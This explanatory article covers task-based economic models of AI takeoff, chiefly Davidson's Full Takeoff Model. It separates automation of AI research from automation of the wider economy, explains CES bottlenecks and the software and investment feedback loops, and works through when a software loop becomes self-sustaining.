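# Automation of AI research and of the wider economy in models of AI takeoff

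## Task-based models of AI takeoff: the basic concepts

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. To predict how long this period will last and what will drive it, many forecasters use task-based models from the economics of automation. These models divide work into many small tasks and track which of them machines can do.

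Some takeoff models keep two separate lists of tasks. The research pool holds the tasks that make up AI research and development (R&D), and the economy pool holds the cognitive tasks that produce goods and services. The separation matters because AI may become good at one pool long before the other. If AI could do most of an AI researcher's work but little of a nurse's, a manager's or a builder's, hospitals and building firms would pay little for it. It would then bring in little money for new chips, but it could still help to design its successor. In the opposite case, AI brings in a lot of revenue across the economy while people still do the research. A model with a single list could show the same percentage of tasks automated in both cases.

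### Measuring a takeoff

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate 100%. Davidson calls the starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. A fifth of the world's labour was worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour.

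On this definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes most office work and much of a plumber's work, such as looking at the leak, working out the cause and deciding what to do next, but not turning the wrench.

The models also need a single quantity that rises as AI improves. Davidson uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. The usual unit of computing power is the FLOP, one step of arithmetic. If the algorithms of 2025 get the same result as those of 2020 from a tenth of the FLOP, then each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, the formula is:

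effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. These rates are continuously compounded, so effective compute triples every year and grows a millionfold in about 13 years. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. This is a simplification, and it leaves out some inputs entirely, such as training data.

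An automation curve plots the share of a task pool that AI can do against effective compute. Davidson explains it with the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of water rising over a landscape of human abilities. The water level represents effective compute, AI can do whatever is under water, and the curve shows how much of the land is covered at each level. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of the economy pool at 10³² FLOP, measured relative to 2020 algorithms, and all of it at 10³⁶ FLOP, which is ten thousand times as much. If the land is flatter, a smaller rise in the water covers it and takeoff is shorter. The research pool has its own curve.

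### How much each task counts

A percentage of tasks means nothing until each task has a weight. In the economy pool, Davidson uses wages in 2020:

weight of a task = wages people earn while doing it ÷ all wages

A task's weight is the total pay for the hours people spend on it, divided by the total pay for all work. Suppose an economy has two workers, an engineer who earns $80 an hour and a nurse who earns $40, and both work the same number of hours. The engineer spends a quarter of the time writing documentation, and the nurse spends a quarter of the time on patient records. The two tasks take equal hours, but documentation gets a weight of 20/120, or about 17%, while patient records get 10/120, or about 8%.

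The weights stay at their 2020 values because automation changes each task's share of spending. Once machines do a task cheaply, its share tends to fall, while the share going to tasks that still need people rises. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If the weights changed with spending, the automated share could fall while AI was getting better.

One drawback of a fixed list of tasks is that new kinds of work keep appearing. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, deal with this by defining tasks broadly. In their model, tilling the soil is a single task, done first with hand tools, then with an ox and plough, and later with a GPS-guided tractor.

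Davidson weights each task in the research pool by its share of R&D, because the aim is to measure how much the task contributes to research output. In practice, the pay that researchers earn on a task serves as a proxy for its contribution. The proxy is rough, because an hour spent choosing an experiment may cost the same as an hour spent tidying up the results but contribute far more.

The same percentage represents far more work in the wider economy than in AI R&D. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, put annual spending at about $20 billion for AI software research and $100 billion for research on computer hardware. Labour income worldwide was around $50 trillion. Automating every task in both fields would therefore raise the automated share of the economy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The two percentages can also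 differ at the same time. In Davidson's example, AI could readily automate 20% of economic tasks when it has already automated 40% of R&D tasks.

### What AI can do and what people use it for

"Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging their workflows so that AI can take on the task, and that they could finish these changes within a year if they made them a priority. An AI that could handle hospital records only after a decade of rebuilding hospital software would not meet the second condition.

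Davidson also separates performing a task from automating it. AI can automate a task only when it performs the task well enough and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does the work. If people write a billion emails a day, AI automates email only when it can write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Davidson leaves the price of running the copies out of the definition because computing power roughly equivalent to a human brain's already rented for about $10 an hour, and the price was falling. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, a firm hands a task to machines once a dollar spent on machines gets at least as much of the task done as a dollar of wages.

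People can keep doing a task after it meets Davidson's conditions. The deployment lag is the time between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it at scale. New technologies have typically taken decades to show up in growth figures. The lag has many possible causes. Workers and firms that stand to lose may try to block the change, and regulators may move slowly. People may also not want to hand decisions over to an AI system, even with good evidence that it is safe.

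For this reason Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI could do, from an impact takeoff, which concerns its effects on the world. Lags in using AI usually delay the impact takeoff, but they don't necessarily make it longer. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 6, and the lag is eight years for the early systems but three for the later, more capable ones. Actual use then reaches 20% in year 8 and 100% in year 9, so the impact takeoff lasts one year even though the capabilities takeoff lasted six.

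### From tasks to output

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. In the task-based version, people and AI can replace each other within a task, but one task can't fully replace another. For example, more bookkeeping doesn't make up for a shortage of nurses. Research has the same structure. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

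A simple example is a firm of ten people whose output depends equally on two tasks, drafting and checking, with five people on each. The amount of each task and total output all start at 1. AI then takes over the drafting, and the five drafters move to checking, which rises to 2. If AI also raises drafting to 2, total output doubles, whichever formula combines the two tasks. The choice of formula starts to matter when AI gets cheap enough to do 100 or 10,000 times the original amount of drafting while the same ten people still do 2 units of checking.

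The simplest choice is the Cobb-Douglas form, which here is the square root of drafting times checking. Every hundredfold increase in drafting multiplies output by ten. The scarce task slows things down, but only mildly, and no amount of drafting runs into a ceiling. (If checking stopped completely, output would still fall to zero.) For research, the *Takeoff speeds report* writes the same idea as

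research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is human labour, C is the effective compute that AI uses for research, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. At f = 0.5, quadrupling C doubles research input. At f = 0.9 the same quadrupling multiplies it by about 3.5.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, adds a dial. For the two-task firm it is

output = (½ × drafting^rho + ½ × checking^rho)^(1/rho)

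The substitution parameter, rho, determines how much an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At rho = 1, the tasks are interchangeable. As rho approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 0, a fixed amount of any one task caps output, however much the others grow, and as rho falls further, output comes closer to depending only on the scarcest task. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which equals 1/(1 − rho), so an elasticity below one corresponds to a negative rho.

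| Drafting by AI (checking stays at 2) | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, CES with rho = −0.5 | Output, CES with rho = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 8 | 2.8 |

If AI takes over a share x of equally weighted tasks and at least keeps up with the people on the rest, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because everyone moves to the remaining work. With unlimited AI, output rises by at most that factor raised to the power 1 − 1/rho. Davidson's best guess for rho is −0.5, which makes the power 3. Most of the gain comes late, when few unautomated tasks remain to limit output. Automating 20% of the tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64.

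Jones and Tonetti call the tasks in such a model "weak links", since a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. When rho is below 0, total output is finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones calculated that infinite software would make the US only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of US output. That calculation corresponds to a rho of −1. At −0.5, the gain would be about 4%.

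The same arithmetic works for both pools, with "output" meaning goods and services in one and research done per year in the other. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, uses one CES function for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. A modeller can choose a different rho for each, so a missing task may hold back research either more or less than it holds back the economy.

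### The software loop and the investment loop

Each pool feeds back into effective compute in a different way. In the software loop, AI does research that improves algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI, which does more research, without any new chips. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

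In the investment loop, AI raises revenue and output across the economy, and part of the proceeds pays for more chips and research, which make AI better. Each round needs new physical capacity, so *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, includes adjustment costs for expanding computing power and other capital.

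## How the Full Takeoff Model separates research tasks from goods and services

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, runs the software loop and the investment loop together. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function takes in capital, human labour, effective compute, a level of automation and total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output the same inputs yield as general technology improves. The outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation the next time step starts with, while Davidson fixes the paths of labour and TFP in advance. Hardware and software research share one automation curve, and goods and services have another.

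### One time step

Each step of the model starts from the effective compute of the largest AI training run so far. Two curves use this to give the share of research tasks and the share of goods and services tasks that AI can do. The model then divides the world's capital, workers and effective compute among software research, hardware research, and goods and services, with a growing fraction going to research. Software research raises algorithmic efficiency, hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and growth in world output raises the number of dollars available to spend. Together these allow a larger training run, which is the starting point for the next step.

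The three links differ in strength and speed. A better algorithm runs at once on every existing chip, but a better chip has to be manufactured first, so the model tracks the world's stock of chips and adds each year's production to it. Economic growth has a weaker effect. If AI raises growth in world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows only four percentage points faster. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls this assumption conservative because, if chips were scarce, more than a proportional share of AI labour would probably go into chip factories. The model counts chip manufacturing as part of goods and services, and chip design as research.

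Davidson first works through a Cobb-Douglas version, which is easier to follow than the CES version in the simulation. Software research has the formula given earlier, L^(1−f) × C^f, and the other two functions add physical capital, K:

hardware research input = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1−f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

world output = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1−f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

As before, L is human labour, C is effective compute and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. Capital means machines and equipment. They do a fixed share of the work, which neither people nor AI can take over. In the full model, software research has a similar fixed component, the computing power used to run experiments.

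The exponents determine how much AI adds to growth in each function. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI does a fraction f of the tasks, it adds 100 × f percentage points to the growth of software research input, 70 × f to hardware research input and 50 × f to world output. Davidson compares these with the growth expected from human investment alone, which is 25% a year for software research, 17% for hardware research and 22% for worldwide spending on chips. AI becomes the larger source of growth in both kinds of research at about 25% automation, but in chip spending only at about 45%. So even if research and economic tasks were equally easy to automate, AI would speed up research before it did much to increase chip budgets. In Davidson's example, AI does 40% of research tasks and 20% of economic ones, which adds 40 points to software research input, 28 to hardware research input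 and 10 to world output. The bottlenecks in the CES version raise the thresholds, and Davidson guessed that about 35% was more realistic for software.

The growth rates for human investment apply after what Davidson calls "wake-up", the point at which companies and governments realize how valuable AI could be. In the best-guess settings, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of economic tasks. Before then, inputs to hardware research grow at about 4% a year and inputs to software research at about 20%.

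The model converts research input into progress using r, the returns to research. For hardware, Davidson divided the growth in FLOP per dollar of graphics processors from 2006 to 2022 (28% a year) by the growth in cumulative research spending (5.4%), which gives an r of 5.2. The data for software were much poorer. Efficiency on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, had improved at 52% a year while research input to computer vision grew at about 20%, which suggests an r of roughly 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on a standard test and would probably make slower progress towards something nobody had built. Both values fall towards zero as each technology nears its physical limits.

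Because r applies to cumulative research, a bigger budget takes time to have an effect. If growth in annual spending on hardware research rose from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach 10% growth.

| Setting | Goods and services | Hardware research | Software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of the work | 50% | 30% | None in the simple version; computing power for experiments in the full model |
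| Yearly growth in human investment after wake-up | 22% (spending on chips) | 17% | 25% |
| Returns to research, r | Not applicable | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| One-off productivity gain of AI over people | 6 times | 60 times | 60 times |
| What the output raises | Dollars for computing power | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency |

### How a task becomes automated

Davidson sets two conditions for automating a task. The first is that AI can do the task, which in the model depends on the size of the largest training run.

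Davidson builds each automation curve around the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of one to eight orders. This gap determines the rest of the curve. Each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks than the last, and the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks, in orders of magnitude, is half the distance from 20% to 100%. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 1% of economic tasks at about 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the effective compute needed for 20%.

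The evidence for the size of the gap is thin and conflicting. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans implies a gap of two orders of magnitude or fewer, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also ignores the fact that AI can be far better than people at some tasks while being very bad at others, which would widen the gap. The limited usefulness of partial automation could narrow it. An AI that can write a presentation only from a specially formatted plan may be of little use until it can do nearly the whole job, so the first 20% of tasks might become automatable only shortly before the rest.

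The research curve depends on the same training run, but Davidson gives hardware and software research slightly lower training requirements than the general economy. AI can therefore do a larger share of research tasks than of tasks in goods and services at any point during takeoff.

The second condition, enough computing power to run the AI, rarely delays automation. The full report puts the requirement at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the hardest tasks and 10¹⁵ for the easiest 20%, with 2020 algorithms. AI has few people to replace in research, as the model starts with 1.6 million people in software research and 16 million in hardware research. Davidson says both figures are 10 to 100 times too high, but that this makes little difference because the size of the training run is nearly always the limit.

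Spare computing power can also make up for a training run that is too small. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson therefore added an option in which AI with less training gets more time to think. He estimates that this could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and it moves the best-guess date of full automation about five years earlier. The option matters especially for software research, where the workforce AI has to match is small and the available computing power would run far more copies of the AI than there are workers.

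### Productivity and bottlenecks in each pool

The 60-fold productivity gain in research is the product of three guesses. AI doesn't need sleep or leisure, which gives a factor of 3. It is better motivated, which gives a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 10 comes from speed. Davidson supposes that AI could think 1,000 times as fast as a person. In the model, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 multiplies effective research input by only 1,000^(2/3), or 100, because parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. A single researcher working 1,000 times as fast avoids the duplication and gets the full 1,000, ten times as much.

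In goods production, Davidson drops the factor for speed, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6. Making every copy as productive as the best human worker could add a further gain, about 100-fold by a naive comparison of incomes. Davidson leaves this gain out of both research and goods production because most researchers are already near the top of the global range, and in other jobs the AI would lack the context to raise everyone's output that much.

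The pools also differ in how much a shortage of capital holds them back. A house needs materials and machinery however many AI planners work on it. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra capital would raise world output about sixfold (fourfold in the full report) but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In a CES function, the largest possible gain from adding cognitive work alone equals capital's share raised to the power 1/rho. When rho is negative, a value closer to zero means that a shortage of capital holds output back less. With the shares in the table, Davidson's guesses imply a rho between capital and cognitive work of about −0.4 in goods and services and about −0.26 in hardware research.

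The best guess for rho between cognitive tasks is −0.5. The calculation used for the ten-person firm implies that automating 40% of research tasks multiplies the research done per year by between 1.7 and 4.6, before any limit from capital or experiments. The boost to progress shrinks over time because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

### How long takeoff takes in each pool

Because the pools have separate curves, the model gives two measures of takeoff, the time from 20% to 100% automation of economic tasks and the same interval for research tasks. Davidson ran five scenarios, with short, medium and long timelines to full automation and with parameters that favour fast ("aggressive") or slow ("conservative") takeoff. Each scenario also had a version in which AI did not speed up its own development.

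| Scenario | Economy, with AI's help (years) | Research, with AI's help (years) | Economy, without (years) | Research, without (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 4.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 56.8 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 32.3 | 46.5 | 49.4 |

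With AI's help, research takes longer than the economy to go from 20% to 100% automation in every row, even though research tasks need less compute. The research interval starts earlier, when AI is still contributing little, so its greater length does not mean that the economy finishes first. By the time AI can do 20% of economic tasks, it is already doing a good part of the research, and progress through the remaining tasks is fast.

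Without AI's help, the pattern reverses in the three best-guess scenarios. This is probably because training runs grow fastest early on, when companies can still raise the fraction of the world's chips that a single run uses. Once that fraction reaches its limit, growth in effective compute from human investment drops from about 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Later parts of the curve then take longer, and the economy interval includes more of them. On average across the table, AI's help makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster.

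These figures use a single value for each parameter. To reflect the uncertainty, Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the simulation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from a range for each parameter. This lowered the median takeoff for the economy from five years to about four, mainly because large FLOP gaps are incompatible with low training requirements for AGI. Separating the two pools, to allow for the possibility that research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, lowered it by about another year, to about three. Davidson ranks the relative ease of automating research fifth among the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed, after the training requirements for AGI, the FLOP gap, the penalty for parallel research and the returns to software research.

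Davidson then used judgment to adjust the results for what the model leaves out. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could let AI cross even a wide gap very quickly, so Davidson added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff in under a year. Otherwise, Davidson expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulation because of delays in deploying AI and the work of gathering training data.

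| Percentile | Economy, simulation (years) | Economy, Davidson's own view (years) | Research, simulation (years) | Research, Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The simulation also shows the order in which research and the economy speed up. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time was 2.4 years for software efficiency and 8.4 years for world output. One year before, they were 0.2 and 0.7 years. Davidson warned that the simulated output growth was too fast because the model has no deployment lag.

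As of 2023, the model's median year for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, with a 10% chance that it would come before late 2029. Bio Anchors, an earlier framework by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute needed for AGI partly from comparisons with the brain and evolution, had given a median of 2053. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirements, so the ten-year difference came from faster growth in spending and from AI's help with research. With a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date moved to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years for the economy but only to 3.7 years for research.

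*Monte Carlo analysis* gives an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100 and a 74% chance of a "slow takeoff". It uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. A takeoff can meet this definition and still take only a few years. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

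### Limits of the model and Davidson's replies

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a playground where anyone can change the settings and rerun the simulation. A later forum review of Davidson's post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". Davidson acknowledged most of the simplifications that critics might object to.

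The model has no physical labour. Every task is either cognitive, and so open to automation by AI, or done by capital. Davidson accepts that a better model would have a third group of tasks and a separate process by which robots take them over, but argues that physical labour matters less than it seems, since even a plumber's skill lies mostly in working out what to do. Davidson also concedes that a 50% share for cognitive labour is too high for the world economy, but argues that the figure matters mainly for the semiconductor industry, because economic growth feeds back into AI through chip production. This defence justifies using the figure to forecast AI capabilities, but is much weaker for forecasts of world output.

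The model's lists of tasks never change, although new kinds of work keep appearing in real economies. Davidson treats a new task as a new use of an old one. If AI can't do the new work, this is equivalent to an unautomated task becoming more important. That already happens in the model, and a lower rho strengthens the effect. If AI creates the new work, this is equivalent to more output on tasks that AI already does, which a higher rho captures. The two cases call for opposite changes to rho, and Davidson doesn't say which is likely to dominate. Davidson still worries that fixed lists cause other problems and make the percentage of tasks AI can do less meaningful.

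In the model, each task also becomes automatable independently of the others. In practice, automating one step often standardises the workflow and makes the next step easier. Davidson agrees, and expects that correcting this assumption would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. Early automation would have no time to make later automation easier in a very fast takeoff, and plenty of time in a very slow one.

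A different objection is that past automation never produced explosive growth, even though machines took over most of the work people did centuries ago. Davidson replies that growth depends on how fast automation happens. Automating 90% of tasks should raise output per person at least tenfold. That is about 1% growth a year if spread over 300 years, but more than 20% a year if it happens over ten.

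When AI takes over a task, the model moves the workers to other tasks at once. If they had to retrain or search for jobs, fewer people would be improving AI in the meantime, so full automation would come later. Davidson thinks this matters if AI replaces whole jobs, but much less if it takes over parts of jobs and people carry on with the rest. The model also leaves out the delay between AI being able to do a task and being used for it, which similarly makes full automation come earlier in the model. Davidson expects this delay to be short in AI research and chip production, which have no customers to win over and face fewer regulations, and longer elsewhere.

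TFP grows at a rate set outside the model, so AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not on medicines, materials or anything else. Letting AI speed up this other research would make takeoff faster. Davidson doubts that the difference would be large at first, because doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately, while doubling the inputs to research only speeds up a process that takes years to produce results. The omission matters more over a longer period. In the model, many decades pass before physical capital doubles every year, which Davidson calls unrealistically slow for a world in which billions of AGIs could design factories that build more factories.

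Readers of the model have also questioned settings that Davidson had little data for. In the discussion under *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, one participant varied the penalty for parallel research, the setting that makes 1,000 researchers worth only 100. With the penalty at 0.7, the model reached full automation in 2027 under the aggressive settings and in 2040 under the best-guess settings. Changing the penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 made more difference when the other settings were more conservative. Other objections in the discussion concern how GDP growth is measured, the chip industry's dependence on Taiwan, and the expansion of automation, which may be harder than Davidson assumed. Davidson's 30% adjustment allows for ordinary delays of this kind, but the growth rates for chip production don't account for a break in supply.

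## What the order of automation changes: a worked example

The Full Takeoff Model's many interacting parts make it hard to see how much of a result comes from the order in which AI takes over the two pools. A single-equation model makes this easier. It covers only software research, uses the Cobb-Douglas form and treats growth in chips as given. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

### The growth rate of software

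This example starts from Davidson's equation for research input, I = L^(1−f) × C^f, where L is human researchers, C is AI's effective compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. "Software" means algorithmic efficiency, and g is a growth rate. Growth rates are continuously compounded, as before, so a rate of 1.0 a year multiplies a quantity by 2.7 each year.

Because the inputs multiply, their growth rates add, each weighted by its exponent:

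gI = (1 − f) × gL + f × gC

If AI does 40% of the research, growth in effective compute gets a weight of 40% and growth in the number of researchers gets 60%.

If research keeps a constant share of the chips, the effective compute it uses grows at the sum of two rates, gS for software and gH for physical compute:

gC = gS + gH

The returns to research, r, then convert research input into software:

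gS = r × gI

Strictly, r applies to cumulative research, but when growth is steady the yearly and cumulative totals grow at the same rate.

Combining the three lines puts gS on both sides, because software is a product of research and also one of its inputs. Solving for gS gives

gS = r × [(1 − f) × gL + f × gH] / (1 − r × f)

The part in square brackets is the growth in research input from more people and more chips. Dividing by 1 − r × f adds the effect of the software loop. Suppose r is 1.25 and f is 0.4, so r × f is 0.5. An extra 1% of software gives AI 1% more effective compute for research, which raises research input by 0.4% and software by another 0.5%. The next round adds 0.25% and the one after that 0.125%. The total approaches 2%, so the loop doubles the original gain.

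The table uses Davidson's best guess of 1.25 for r and 0.25 a year for growth in human researchers. Physical compute grows at 0.5 a year, roughly the sum of Davidson's 22% growth in spending on chips and 28% growth in FLOP per dollar.

| Share of research done by AI (f) | Multiplier from the loop | Software growth per year (gS) | Time for software to double | Effective compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
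| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 2.2 years | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 17 months | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 months | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 months | 2.5 |

The first 20 percentage points of automation add 0.19 to software growth, and the third 20 points add 1.1.

### Where the formula breaks down

At f = 0.8, r × f equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. Each round of the loop is as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit and software growth never settles at a steady rate.

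In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson illustrates full automation with an example in which 1,000 AGIs take a year to double the total amount of research ever done. Software efficiency then rises by a factor of 2^r, which is about 2.4 when r is 1.25, so the same chips can run 2,400 AGIs. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about ten months, and each later doubling is faster than the one before. Davidson calls this a "software singularity". If r were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last, which Davidson calls a "software fizzle".

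The same reasoning works for partial automation. If the number of people and chips stays fixed, the first doubling raises research input by a factor of 2^(r × f). At f = 0.6 the factor is 1.7, so the second doubling takes about 14 months. At f = 0.8 the factor is exactly 2, so the second doubling takes a year, like the first.

The software loop therefore sustains itself once r × f reaches 1. Software would then keep growing without more researchers or chips, whatever the rest of the economy did. Below that point, software growth would fade to zero unless people or chips were added. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the condition for fully automated research with a fixed amount of compute: software efficiency goes to infinity in a finite time if and only if r is greater than 1. In practice, physical limits would stop it first.

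The threshold depends heavily on r, which ranged from 0.8 to 5 in Davidson's simulations. When r is 5, the loop sustains itself once AI does 20% of the research. When r is 2.5, AI has to do 40%. When r is 0.8, the loop doesn't sustain itself even if AI does all the research.

Growth can also take off without a self-sustaining software loop. The growth model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by how much computation they need, with separate distributions for research tasks and output tasks. Growth takes off once the combined automation of research and output has gone far enough. Automating enough output tasks alone also leads to explosive growth, because the economy can then keep accumulating capital.

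### Three orders of automation

The example compares orders of automation by varying f and gH while keeping r and gL fixed. In a research-first takeoff, AI does much of the research but brings in less money for chips, and the reverse is true in an economy-first takeoff. The third case, in which the two pools are automated together, lies in between.

| Order | f | Physical compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Software's share of that growth |
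|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-first | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Together | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Economy-first | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 40% |

Effective compute grows fastest in the research-first case, even though physical compute grows only half as fast as in the economy-first case. Matching that growth with only 20% of research automated would require physical compute to grow about fivefold every year, a continuous growth rate of about 1.6.

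Chips still matter in a research-first takeoff, despite the 80% share, because the AI researchers that improve software run on them. If physical compute stopped growing, software growth in the research-first case would fall from 2.0 to 0.5. Each extra percentage point of growth in physical compute adds three points to software growth in that case, one point in the middle case and a third of a point in the economy-first case. Up to the threshold, automating more research makes software progress more sensitive to the supply of chips. Software growth can sustain itself without more chips only beyond the threshold.

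### How long one pool stays ahead

The order of automation depends on the distance between the two automation curves. Suppose AI can do any given share of the research pool with a tenth of the effective compute it needs for the same share of the economy pool. In Davidson's best-guess curve for the economy, the last 80% of tasks become automatable as effective compute grows 10,000-fold, so each tenfold increase adds about 20 percentage points on average. With research's tenfold lead, AI that can do 60% of the research pool can do roughly 40% of the economy pool.

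The distance in effective compute stays the same however fast AI improves, but the lead in calendar time does not:

lead in years = ln(10) / growth rate of effective compute = 2.3 / growth rate

At a growth rate of 1.0 a year, which the first table gives for 20% automation of research, the lead lasts about 2.3 years. At the research-first rate of 2.5 a year, it lasts about 11 months. For the lead to last 2.3 years at that faster rate, the economy pool would need around 300 times as much effective compute as research.

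A head start in automating research therefore lets AI do the rest of the economy's cognitive work sooner. For the same reason, Davidson's median takeoff for the economy became shorter when the simulation allowed research to be easier to automate. If the economy pool leads instead, research catches up after about 17 months at the economy-first rate of 1.7.

These figures describe what AI can do, not what people use it for. If other industries take years longer than AI research to deploy AI, research could remain more automated in practice long after AI can do most other cognitive work.

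### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is bottlenecks, which slow software growth and can remove the threshold at 0.8. The Cobb-Douglas form sets no ceiling on research input, but with Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for rho, automating 60% of tasks raises research input to at most about 16 times what the same people could do alone. In the research-first case, research input grows at 1.6 a year and the number of researchers at only 0.25, so research input would reach that ceiling in about two years unless AI took over more tasks. When rho is negative, no fixed share of automation below 100% can sustain the loop by itself. A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow research further.

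*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out what the condition becomes when tasks are bottlenecks for one another. In this model, AI progress raises both efficiency (the amount of research AI gets from each unit of compute on tasks it can already do) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). With a fixed number of researchers and chips, the loop sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, AI has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

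Both conditions require a quantity to more than double each time cumulative research doubles. One is AI's supply of research labour, which gives the familiar requirement that r be greater than 1. The other is the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. At the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses (a rho of about −0.64), halving the share of those tasks raises the ceiling about sixfold. The share therefore has to halve at least once for every 2.6 doublings of cumulative research.

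So what matters now is how quickly the remaining human share of research shrinks, not whether AI has reached a particular share. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without limit even though AI never fully automates research. Tadepalli's central estimates satisfy both conditions, but only barely satisfy the one on efficiency, and the loop sustains itself in 49% of the simulations.

The example also keeps r constant, whereas in the Full Takeoff Model it falls by a fixed amount for every tenfold improvement in software. A falling r slows growth, especially in the research-first case. If r fell from 1.25 to 1.0, software growth would fall from 2.0 to 1.0 in the research-first case, but only from 0.67 to 0.5 in the economy-first case. If r were 1.5, the research-first figure would be 6.0, so small errors in r matter far more when AI does most of the research. The example's lack of a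 penalty for parallel research doesn't affect the threshold, because Davidson calculated r by comparing past software progress with past growth in research, and the estimate therefore already reflects any duplicated work.

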